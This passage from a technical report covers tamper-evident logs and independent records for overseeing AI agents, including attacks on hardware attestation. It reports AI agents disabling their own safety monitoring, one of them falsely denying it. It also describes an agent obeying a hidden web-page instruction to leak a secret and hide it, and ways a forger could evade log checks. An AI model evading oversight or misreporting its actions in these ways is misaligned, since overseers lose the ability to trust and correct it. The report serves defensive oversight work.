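Logging at fixed intervals would also reveal that entries had been cut. Ma and Tsudik object that most systems log events when they happen, and that a fixed rate wastes resources. The waste would be small for a pump robot, since one entry every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, or about 4.4 megabytes at 512 bytes each. But a power failure would leave the same kind of gap, so the overseer would still have to find out why the entries stopped.

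### Proofs from a tree of hashes

Checking an old entry in a hash chain against a recent checkpoint means going through every entry in between. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) estimate that this could take 800 megabytes of data for a random event in a log of 80 million events, while their own design needs 3 kilobytes.

It uses a Merkle tree. With eight entries, the operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single one called the root. Suppose an overseer has a trusted copy of the root and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The operator supplies three hashes, and the overseer computes:

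1. the hash of entry 3, joined with the supplied hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for entries 3–4;
2. that result, joined with the supplied hash for entries 1–2, which gives the hash for entries 1–4;
3. that result, joined with the supplied hash for entries 5–8, which gives the root.

If the computed hash matches the trusted root, entry 3 is in the log, unaltered. This is called an inclusion proof. Each extra hash doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so a proof for a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

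A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the whole of a shorter one. Suppose the overseer saved the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator sends the hash for entries 5–8. The overseer hashes this together with the old root, and the result should match the new root. If someone has changed entry 3 in the meantime, the two won't match. Other lengths take a few more hashes, but *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit that works out to 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, for a million entries.

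*RFC 9162* describes version 2.0 of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A certification authority submits each new certificate to a log and receives a signed timestamp, and browsers can refuse certificates that lack one. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, although the logs don't stop an authority from issuing a certificate to an impostor.

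*Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to the actions of AI agents. The cryptography is easy to adapt, but no one obviously fills the website owner's role. A website owner can spot a false entry because they know which certificates they requested. An overseer usually can't do this, because they are reading the agent's log to find out what the agent did.

### Two versions of one log

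A dishonest operator can also keep two trees and show them to different readers. A maintenance contractor might show the overseer a log in which the seal went in smoothly, but show the seal's manufacturer one in which it slipped, to get a refund. Each reader's inclusion and consistency proofs succeed, because each version is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can evade their checks this way, and say that users must therefore treat the log as a trusted third party.

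The two readers can catch the contractor by comparing the roots they received. If the contractor signs every root, two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that it presented two histories. If one reader has the root for 900 entries and the other has the root for 1,000, they can ask for a proof that the longer log extends the shorter one, which the contractor cannot produce. The contractor also can't return to a single version unnoticed. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) explains that if a reader insists that each new log extend the last one, a log's operator has to maintain the deception forever, and a single slip will reveal it.

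Relying on readers to meet by chance is risky, so a log can have witnesses, independent parties that collect signed roots and demand consistency proofs. In Crosby and Wallach's design, clients forward each root to these parties, called auditors, as soon as they receive it. Not every auditor has to check every root, as long as one does. The design assumes that at least one auditor is incorruptible.

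Haber and Stornetta proposed a way to keep a forger from choosing friendly witnesses. The document's hash determines which *k* people from a public directory must sign and date it. If half the people in the directory are corrupt and *k* is 40, a forger would have to try about 2⁴⁰ versions of the document, roughly a trillion, to find one whose witnesses would all be corrupt. This protection fails if the contractor can fill the directory with its own accounts.

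### Recorders for AI agents

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine most of these parts. Their software intercepts each tool call an agent makes and writes an event with eight fields:

- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules that assessed it
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had consulted
- the versions of the software involved
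- any other agent that delegated the task

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because reasoning traces differ between models and providers may forbid logging them.

The recorder links the events in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree over each batch of 100. It hashes each tree's root together with the previous result and publishes the new 32-byte result on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. The events stay private. The operator can encrypt each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can read only those three.

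The whole process took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. It therefore added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, less than the paper's summary implies, since the summary presents the totals as additions. Publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

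Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The table shows the share of attacks that each version of the recorder detected.

| Attack | Hash chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

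The chain alone missed changes to the last event, which has no later event to expose them. The perfect scores are better evidence that the software works as designed than that it would withstand a determined opponent. The simulated attacker must have left the later hashes alone, since one who recomputed them would have beaten the chain every time. The published roots are the main defense against an attacker who does recompute them, but they leave a gap. At one event per second, 100 seconds pass between roots, which is long enough to remove the record of a seal that slipped for 30 seconds.

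The blockchain is often optional. Bindschaedler and colleagues say write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and parties who already agree on an auditor may do better with a transparency log or a timestamping service. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on whom to trust.

Common standards are at an early stage. *RFC 9162*, published through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has only experimental status. It covers website certificates but notes that its mechanism could log any kind of data. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe an IETF draft for agent audit logs, with a hash chain and optional signatures. The draft has no Merkle trees, no published roots and no way to disclose single events, so on its own it would let the operator recompute the chain.

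Chatbot conversations need yet another structure, because a user can reword an earlier message and continue from there, which creates a legitimate second branch. *VCT* (2026) gives each round of a conversation a hash that includes its parent's, and commits to the last hash of every branch, so that a verifier can tell a legitimate branch from an altered one.

### False entries, faithfully kept

All these methods protect an entry from the moment the log commits to it. Kelsey wrote in an email, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

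This condition is reasonable for a computer that an intruder might break into, because there is normally a period before the break-in when its log entries can be trusted. An AI agent may have no such period. If training has rewarded a robot for hiding failures, its software could write "Seal seated" at 14:11 while the seal is slipping. The chain would then preserve the false entry, the timestamp would date it correctly, and every witness would confirm that nobody had changed it since.

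The software could also write nothing at 14:11, and the chain would still be valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder cannot log an action that bypasses it. Completeness depends on what writes the log, which for most agents is the harness, the software that also carries out the agent's actions.

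## Who writes the record of an AI agent's actions

When the harness writes the only log of an agent's actions, an overseer must rely on the harness's account. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether anyone can check such an account. The title comes from the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove what the party did.

A log can be incomplete without anyone meaning to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends three in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the logs lacked 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 logs had at least one gap. SWE-agent had refused to run nearly all of the missing calls, so the logs mostly omitted attempts rather than completed actions. An overseer might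 still want to know about an attempt, such as one to delete backups.

### Sixteen frameworks, each with one writer

Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing like it. The other three kept a log that the framework only added to, but nothing else wrote to it. One of these logs also had a checksum, which the framework computed itself.

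A language model read the source code in three separate passes and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company also found no framework that qualified, and it agreed with the first model on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. People re-judged other parts of the audit but not this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code. A company that uses one of the sixteen frameworks could still add its own outside record.

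The researchers then tested whether a hash chain, which exposes later changes to a log, would make the log truthful. They added one to aider, a coding harness, and modified aider to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never wrote, claiming that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the logs after aider wrote them.

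### What readers could tell from the log

A reader might still notice that something is wrong. To measure this, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt 14 coding tasks twice each, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. For each of the 140 runs, three models read the log, the failing test's output from before the run, and the final code change. The models had to name the fault the agent was dealing with and quote the passages that supported their answer.

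The researchers also altered a copy of each of 115 logs by removing one item, rewriting one or adding one that never happened. They refined these changes until Claude Sonnet 5, shown the original and the copy side by side, identified the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers then saw one log at a time and said whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Named the fault | Quotations it called corroborated | Quotations that were corroborated | Altered logs flagged | Clean logs flagged |
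|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | not tested | not tested | 37% | 10% |

The logs were clearly useful, since the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs when they had only the final code. But the models overstated by 18 to 55 percentage points the share of their quotations that was corroborated, even under a generous standard that counted anything other than the agent's own words, such as a tool's output. Only 16% to 22% of their quotations came from material that the harness had not written, and all of that was the test output and code change that the researchers supplied.

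Gemini caught the most altered logs, but it also flagged two in five clean ones. Sonnet 5 was better at telling altered logs from clean ones, but it missed half of the alterations. If 10% of the logs in an archive contained alterations like these, a log that Sonnet 5 accepted would still have a 5.7% chance of being altered, and one that the human panel accepted would have a 7.2% chance.

Omissions were especially hard to notice. The researchers asked two of the models directly whether aider's logs were faithful. Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged honest logs more often than incomplete ones. Both did much better on the invented sentence, which Sonnet 5 flagged in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet 5 quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every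 time.

Stronger models are now available and may catch more rewritten or invented entries. But they can't catch an omission that leaves the rest of the log consistent, because the log would look the same if the missing event had never happened.

### Keeping a second record

The study's remedy is a second writer, a party outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. A harness has to communicate with the model and has to act on its environment, so the second writer records at those two points:

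1. A proxy, a program that relays traffic between the harness and the model, copies every request and every reply.
2. Another program records each process that starts on the agent's machine, the code it returns when it ends, and each file that changes.
3. Both programs write to a ledger that the harness cannot alter. A hash chain links the entries, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. After the run, a short script splits the harness's log into items, such as a passage of the model's text, the details of a tool call, or a tool's output.
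5. One check looks for each ledger item in the log, and a reverse check looks for each log item in the ledger.

Suppose the pump robot sends its readings to a model in a data centre through such a proxy. The comparison might look like this:

| Second writer's ledger | Robot's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Command to open the housing | Command to open the housing | Match |
| Reading that the seal slipped | No entry | Omission |
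| Pressure of 2.1 bar | Pressure of 3.4 bar | Rewrite |
| No entry | "Final inspection passed" | Fabrication |

Software makes the comparison, so no one has to notice that a log reads oddly. Simply giving the three models the ledger did not help them name the fault more often. The researchers did not test whether it would have helped them spot alterations.

Each log format needs its own rule, 15 to 26 lines of code, for splitting the log into items. It may also need exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes. The rest of the system takes about 230 lines of code. The proxy adds roughly a millisecond to each model call, and the ledger needs about one to three times as much storage as the logs. The extra code, delay and storage are therefore a weak reason not to keep a ledger. Privacy is a better reason for caution, because the ledger holds a second copy of everything the model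 receives, including any customer data.

### How much the comparison catches

Dai and colleagues tested the checks on several sets of runs. The test with GPT-5.5 and three harnesses is the most realistic, because an auditor normally has only one copy of a log and must use rules written before seeing it. The researchers fixed every rule and exemption before those runs began.

| Runs | Omissions reported | Fabrications reported | Rewrites reported | Clean logs flagged by the reverse check |
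|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aider, modified to write falsely | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | none made | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5, two more harnesses | 21 of 21 | 21 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 0 of 56 |

In the main test, the checks reported 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. In the archive where 10% of logs are altered, a log that passes the checks would have a 0.3% chance of being altered, compared with 5.7% for one that Sonnet 5 accepts. When the researchers compared 199 clean logs with the ledger from a different task, the reverse check flagged all of them, so the lack of false alarms in the main test was not simply due to lax rules.

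Two of the other results depended on changes the researchers made to their planned checks. In the DeepSeek test, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, and this fell to 1 only after they added more exemptions. In the last test, the planned script found only 3 of 8 omissions in one harness's database files until the researchers decoded the files properly, after which it found all 8.

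The search for omissions also flagged 15 of the 84 clean logs in the main test. These flags were correct, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from all 15 logs. But an overseer who gets such an alert on 15 of SWE-agent's 28 logs may start ignoring alerts, and would then miss a deliberate omission. SWE-agent's developers would need to fix the ordinary gaps first.

The researchers also gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and had it try to insert 100 fabrications that the checks would miss. The reverse check caught all 65 that contained new text. It accepted all 35 that repeated something genuine from the same log, since the ledger contained those words. A robot could therefore copy a real "pressure test passed" from its first attempt to a later one that failed without being caught. The researchers then changed the rule so that, in most cases, one ledger item could support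 only one log item. The new rule caught all 50 fabrications in the second round of attacks, but it also flagged a few clean logs that the original rule had accepted.

### False results that reach the model

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the log. Dai and colleagues modified mini-SWE-agent, another research harness, so that whenever the task's test failed, it sent the model a message that the test had passed and wrote the same message in the log.

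The proxy copied the false message because the model had received it, so the proxy's copy matched the log. The record of processes revealed the deception. A program returns an exit code when it ends, and by convention any code other than zero means failure. The test program had returned a failure code in 11 of the 14 runs. The check caught all 11 and raised no alarms on 14 ordinary runs.

In two of the runs, the fault was still there at the end. Sonnet 5 correctly reported both faults as unfixed when given only the harness's log, but wrongly reported that the agent had fixed them when also given the ledger. Two runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a second record can mislead a reader if it accurately reproduces a false statement.

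The checks can also miss changes to the final tool output, because a run often ends before the harness sends that output back to the model through the proxy. The one rewrite that the checks missed in the main test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in a final test output, which is probably the line an overseer cares about most. An exit code can show that a test program failed, but the ledger doesn't record what the program printed. The reverse check also ignores prompts the harness writes, so a forger could add an instruction that the user never gave.

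All of these runs were coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes, where starting a program or changing a file is itself the action. For the pump, the ledger could show that the robot's software sent a command to tighten the bolts, but not that the bolts turned. If a faulty gauge sends a false reading, both records will contain it. Independent sensors would have to supply the evidence of what physically happened.

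### Who controls the second record

The second writer is useful only if the harness cannot write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the main test, the researchers enforced this by blocking the harness's network access except through the proxy and by giving the programs that wrote the two accounts separate database permissions. No outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

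Two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 show why these permissions matter. In each, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user that it had not. OpenAI suggested that this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that the company did not consider these its most severe incidents.

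The false denial alone is not evidence that the agent planned to escape oversight, but anyone relying on its report would have believed the monitoring was intact. A second writer has the same weakness if the agent can switch it off, so the agent's permissions must not extend to the ledger, even when its task is to repair or move the surrounding software.

The organisation running the agent could rewrite the ledger too. Dai and colleagues guarded against this by retrieving the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls from the main test. Every copy matched the ledger exactly, and the checks gave the same results with either source. For the two harnesses added later, which received the model's replies as a stream, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

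A provider's copies cover what passed between the harness and the model, not what happened on the agent's machine. They are independent of the operator only if the provider and the operator are different organisations. When an AI company runs its own model on its own computers, it holds both sets of records, so an outside auditor would need a third party to keep a copy.

### Claims that someone can check

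Even with good records, an overseer has to know what those records are supposed to establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email". The firm doesn't specify which emails or dates the statement covers, what counts as approval, or which records would show whether the statement is true.

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Anyone checking the claim must also be able to obtain the records. These choices have to come before the check, so that nobody can adjust the claim to fit the evidence. A claim that every action met a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

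- Contradicted, if the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- Supported, if the evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each one met the policy.
- Undecidable, in all other cases, with the auditor naming the record that is missing.

A single violation is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it requires evidence about every action. When the violation is the absence of something, such as an approval, the record that should contain it must also be complete, because the approval may have been given but be missing from the record.

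### Four emails in March

Zhao applies this to an invented firm whose agent summarises legal documents and emails them. The auditable version of the firm's claim covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Version 3 of policy P-7 requires a signed-in person to approve a grant for each email before the agent sends it, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

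The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records every external delivery and hashes each attachment itself. At first, the auditor has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step and allow emails to any address. From these, the auditor can learn what the agent could do but not what it did in March, and so cannot tell whether the claim is true. The auditor then examines the emails.

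| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server | Mail gateway | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names a grant | A person approved this recipient and attachment three seconds before the agent logged the send | Same recipient and attachment | Meets the policy |
| tx-23 | Records a confirmation in the chat window but no grant | Complete log with no matching grant | Delivered to an outside address | Breaks the policy |
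| tx-31 | Names no grant and lacks the identifier linking it to other records | Log for that hour lost in a storage move | Delivered | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No entry, though the log's signatures and hash chain verify | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

Email tx-23 is enough to contradict the firm's claim. The auditor can't call tx-31 a violation, because its grant may have been in the lost log. The auditor also can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. The auditor might have been able to tell if the gateway had recorded which program sent each message.

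The confirmation for tx-23 shows only that the agent's chat window logged a click under someone's account, not that the person approved sending that file to that recipient. A draft internet standard on AI agents' identities, which Zhao cites, similarly states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

Naming the recipient and the attachment's hash in the grant closes this gap. Suppose a person approves sending a two-page summary to the firm's outside lawyer. The recipient won't match the grant if the agent sends the summary to a journalist, and the hash won't match if it sends the lawyer the full case file. One grant can list several documents for the same recipient, so the person doesn't have to approve every email separately. Zhao also suggests having the gateway check for a grant before it delivers a message, which would have stopped tx-23 as well as revealing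 it.

An approval for the pump could likewise name the pump, the valve to close first and the exact sequence of steps, rather than "continue the repair". The approval would still not show what the person understood when they gave it, which depends partly on what their screen displayed.

### Identical records in two possible worlds

Zhao proves that some claims are undecidable. Suppose the agent's log lists two emails, *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant. The agent may have sent only these emails, or it may also have sent *c* without a grant and left it out of the log.

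An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same text in both worlds and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the world with *c*, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world without it, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict must return "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's log don't change this, because *c* never entered the log. A gateway's record would differ between the two worlds, so an auditor could use it to tell them apart.

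Zhao derives three necessary conditions for supporting a claim when the audited party could leave out a violation. Records that the audited party does not write must be able to rule out an unrecorded violation. If the policy requires approvals, independent records must show that a person approved each action, including its relevant details. Auditors must test completeness separately from integrity. Meeting these conditions is not sufficient. For instance, the gateway's record supports the firm's claim only if no email can bypass the gateway.

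The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never records one that did not happen. This is reasonable for forbidden emails, since inventing one would only incriminate the firm. It doesn't suit a claim that the robot pressure-tested every pump, because the audited party would be tempted to invent a test, much as the modified aider did. The same reasoning still extends to that case: if the robot's log would contain "pressure test passed" whether or not the test took place, the log alone cannot show that it did.

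An undecidable claim can still be very likely or very unlikely. Zhao's rule must never be wrong, but an overseer deciding whether to restart a pump can act on a high probability. The checks in *Hearsay* missed one of 30 omissions in the main test, so a clean result is strong evidence but not the certainty Zhao's rule requires. Zhao's case is a teaching example with invented records, and nobody has yet tested how reliably or quickly auditors can apply the method.

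### Logging and oversight duties in the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, but it does not specify who must write the records. As Zhao points out, it also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A log that only the harness writes could apparently satisfy the article's wording and still leave an overseer unable to detect an omission.

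Article 14 requires the people overseeing a high-risk system to be able to understand its limitations and to watch for automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. A log of their confirmations is not evidence that they met either requirement. Requiring people to confirm every action separately may encourage them to approve without thinking, which is one reason Zhao prefers permissions that cover a defined batch of actions.

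According to the trade association Leaseurope, these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. According to the regulation, the heavy burden on companies comes partly from delays in preparing technical standards. The regulation also gives synthetic-media generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement in Article 50.

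Zhao recommends that regulators issue guidance asking each organisation to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. To protect privacy, the second record should keep only the details needed for a verdict, with limits on access and storage time. Even if regulators adopt this advice, many existing agents may not be covered, because the postponed rules will apply to high-risk systems already in use on the starting date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

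## Hardware attestation and the reviewer's screen

A second writer's ledger is only as reliable as the program that writes it. Whoever runs that program could replace it with a version that drops awkward entries, and a remote overseer would have no obvious way to notice. Remote attestation can reveal such a swap, as it could for the camera unit's recording program. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area in which the processor isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

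### Checking a program from a distance

Suppose the water company has published the code of its ledger program, and a computer at the pumping station runs the program in a TEE. The check has four steps:

1. As the program loads, the hardware computes a hash of its code, known as the measurement.
2. The overseer's computer sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses only once.
3. The hardware puts the measurement and the nonce in a report and signs it with a protected key.
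4. The overseer's computer checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificate, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurement with the value it expects from the published code.

Without the nonce, the station could run the approved program once, save the report and send it again every night while running something else. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a nonce shows only how recent the signature is, and the values in the report may be much older. The measurement might describe what the machine loaded at startup three weeks ago. An intruder could have taken over the program since then without changing the measurement, much as the compromised Android phones still produced clean security reports.

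The report can also cover a particular result. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a program *f* that receives an input *x* and produces an output *r*. The hardware signs two values:

*m* = H(*f*)

*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

Changing the program changes *m*, and changing the input or output afterwards changes *d*. A valid report therefore shows that this code, on this kind of chip, turned this input into this output.

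Like a signed recording, attestation doesn't show that the input was true. If the robot's software passes on a false pressure reading, the approved ledger program will record it and all four steps will still succeed.

### Guardrails and model servers

Jin and colleagues applied attestation to guardrails, which are programs that check an AI agent's messages or actions and block unsafe ones. A company may say its agent has a guardrail, but customers can't see whether it runs. The researchers put a public guardrail inside a measured program, which then loaded the company's private agent. Each answer could come with a signed report, so customers could confirm, without seeing the agent's code, that the guardrail had run.

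The researchers tried changing a line of the guardrail, a byte of the report and the text of the answer, and verification detected every change. Answers and guardrail checks took 25% to 38% longer than on an ordinary server, and each report added about a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, mainly because the whole program had to fit in protected memory.

The proof was much better than the guardrail. One of the two guardrails that Jin and colleagues tested recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in a set of chatbot conversations. A dishonest developer can also practise against a public guardrail until something harmful gets through, and the report for that answer will still be valid. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as a proof of safety.

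Their agent also used GPT-5.1 through an outside service. The report covered the program that called the model but not the model itself, so the customer had to decide whether to trust the service. An operator can close this gap by running the model on protected hardware. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for a server with such hardware, needs two reports because the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) each attest to their own state. It includes a nonce in the GPU's report too.

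*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out what attestation would let an outsider check about an AI system that scores grant applications. They could confirm that the server loaded the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. They could also compare the hash of the file the model read with the hash of the original application in the agency's submission system, which ties the input to a record outside the protected machine. Attestation is less useful for a pump because a pressure reading has no such original.

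### Two genuine ledgers

An operator could also keep two versions of a log, as the contractor did, by running two copies of the approved ledger program. Both copies would pass attestation because both run the approved code.

In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) built CORDE, a system that protects users' data from the company that runs the agent. Before anything derived from a user's data leaves the protected server, the software must record its exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a ledger that the user can read. If the ledger does not confirm the entry, the server does not send the data.

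In a demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention it. The agent obeyed and answered with only the opening hours, but the user found the secret in the ledger's record of outgoing requests.

Each copy of the ledger program creates its own key pair inside the protected area when it starts, so a second copy would have a different key. The private key never leaves the protected area, and the public key identifies the ledger. The attested model server sends the user the public key of the ledger it is bound to, and the user rules out a second ledger by accepting only records signed with the matching private key.

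This is stronger than an ordinary log because the approved code has to write each entry before it acts. The ledger should therefore be complete for everything that leaves the server, provided that the code has no way to send anything out without logging it. Users or their auditors have to check this by reading the code. On a benchmark in which agents make many calls to outside services, the entries added 0.44% to the time per task. That figure compares two versions of the same protected system, so it leaves out the time added by the protection itself.

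An overseer could ask that a similar rule apply to an agent's commands. The station's computer would record "open the housing" in the attested ledger before passing the command to the robot's arm. But the record would depend on hardware whose protections researchers have repeatedly broken.

### Attacks on protected processors

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The processor encrypts protected memory, but on current servers the same data in the same location always produces the same encrypted text under the same key, which leaks information. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided this weakness but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server design covers up to a terabyte.

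The Battering RAM attack exposed data on protected servers with a device that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers took part. WireTap extracted the keys that Intel's SGX technology uses for attestation. Its researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that an attacker with such a key can pose as genuine SGX hardware while running code with no protection.

Both attacks worked on an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the newer type with equipment costing under $1,000. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them sign reports for any software. They also passed Nvidia's check while running the work without protection, by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. They extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server chips.

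Some attacks in 2026 went further than earlier ones by requiring no physical access. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack in which a malicious cloud host could read and change a customer's protected memory on AMD servers and forge the attestation reports, with a 100% success rate. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation on one generation of AMD server chips using only software. In September, *Mior* (2026) forged AMD attestation reports with a different software attack.

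The other new attack, DDRop, does need brief physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built a device from $159 of parts that makes a server keep using old data as if it were current (*DDRop*, 2026). On Intel's TDX technology, they replaced the measurement of their own virtual machine with that of a trusted one, and the genuine hardware signed it, so they did not need to steal a key. Earlier attacks on up-to-date TDX systems had only read data, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

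| Attack | What failed | Physical access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Protection of memory on older Intel and AMD servers | Yes |
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of Intel SGX attestation keys | Yes |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Secrecy of Intel SGX and TDX attestation keys, and of keys inside AMD virtual machines; reliability of Nvidia attestation that depends on Intel's | Yes |
| Fabricked (2026) | Protection of memory and reliability of attestation on AMD servers | No |
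| Extraction of the root secret (2026) | Secrecy of the root secret for attestation on one AMD generation | No |
| Mior (2026) | Protection of memory and reliability of attestation on AMD servers | No |
| DDRop (2026) | Guarantee that protected memory is current on Intel and AMD servers; reliability of Intel TDX attestation | Yes, briefly |

Neither Intel nor AMD regards the physical attacks as product failures. Intel (2025) classes them as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for a fix. Existing chips may not be fixable, since Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption through an update.

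The manufacturers' position makes sense for a bank that rents servers from a cloud company and mainly fears other customers, but it makes less sense when the suspect is the machine's owner. An AI company that attests to its own logs on its own servers controls both the building and the host software, so it could use either kind of attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get access, including rogue technicians, people who handle the equipment in transit, and authorities that can compel a data centre to let them in.

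An AI agent in a data centre cannot install a circuit board, though it could use a software attack if it gained enough control of the host machine. The pump robot has arms and is alone with the station's computer at night, so it could install a board if somebody supplied one. An operator who worries about this should probably keep the attested computer somewhere else.

### Whose machine it is

Since the hardware will not improve soon, one response is to check who manages it. In *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), an organisation signs the unique identifier of each processor it manages. A verifier performs the usual attestation, then checks that the processor in the report is on the organisation's signed list. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. An attacker using a key stolen from a machine at home would fail it, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a processor that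 is not on the list.

Intel and AMD have comparable schemes for their own chips. Sakurai, who works for a company in this business, argues that these don't carry over to other makers' hardware. All of these schemes move the overseer's trust from the chip to the organisation that guards it. That helps if a well-run data centre hosts the ledger for somebody else's robot, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest host, who is the one in a position to use the software attacks of 2026.

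A client may also be connected to a different machine from the one that passed attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the standard encryption for internet connections. A client could verify a genuine server but send its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Sakurai suggests that checking who manages the machine would help here too.

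Attestation is still useful to an overseer. It stops an operator from secretly swapping the ledger program on a machine that somebody else guards, and it means that cheating on other machines requires some skill and planning. But a valid report from a machine under the suspect's control should raise an overseer's confidence only modestly.

### Running the calls again

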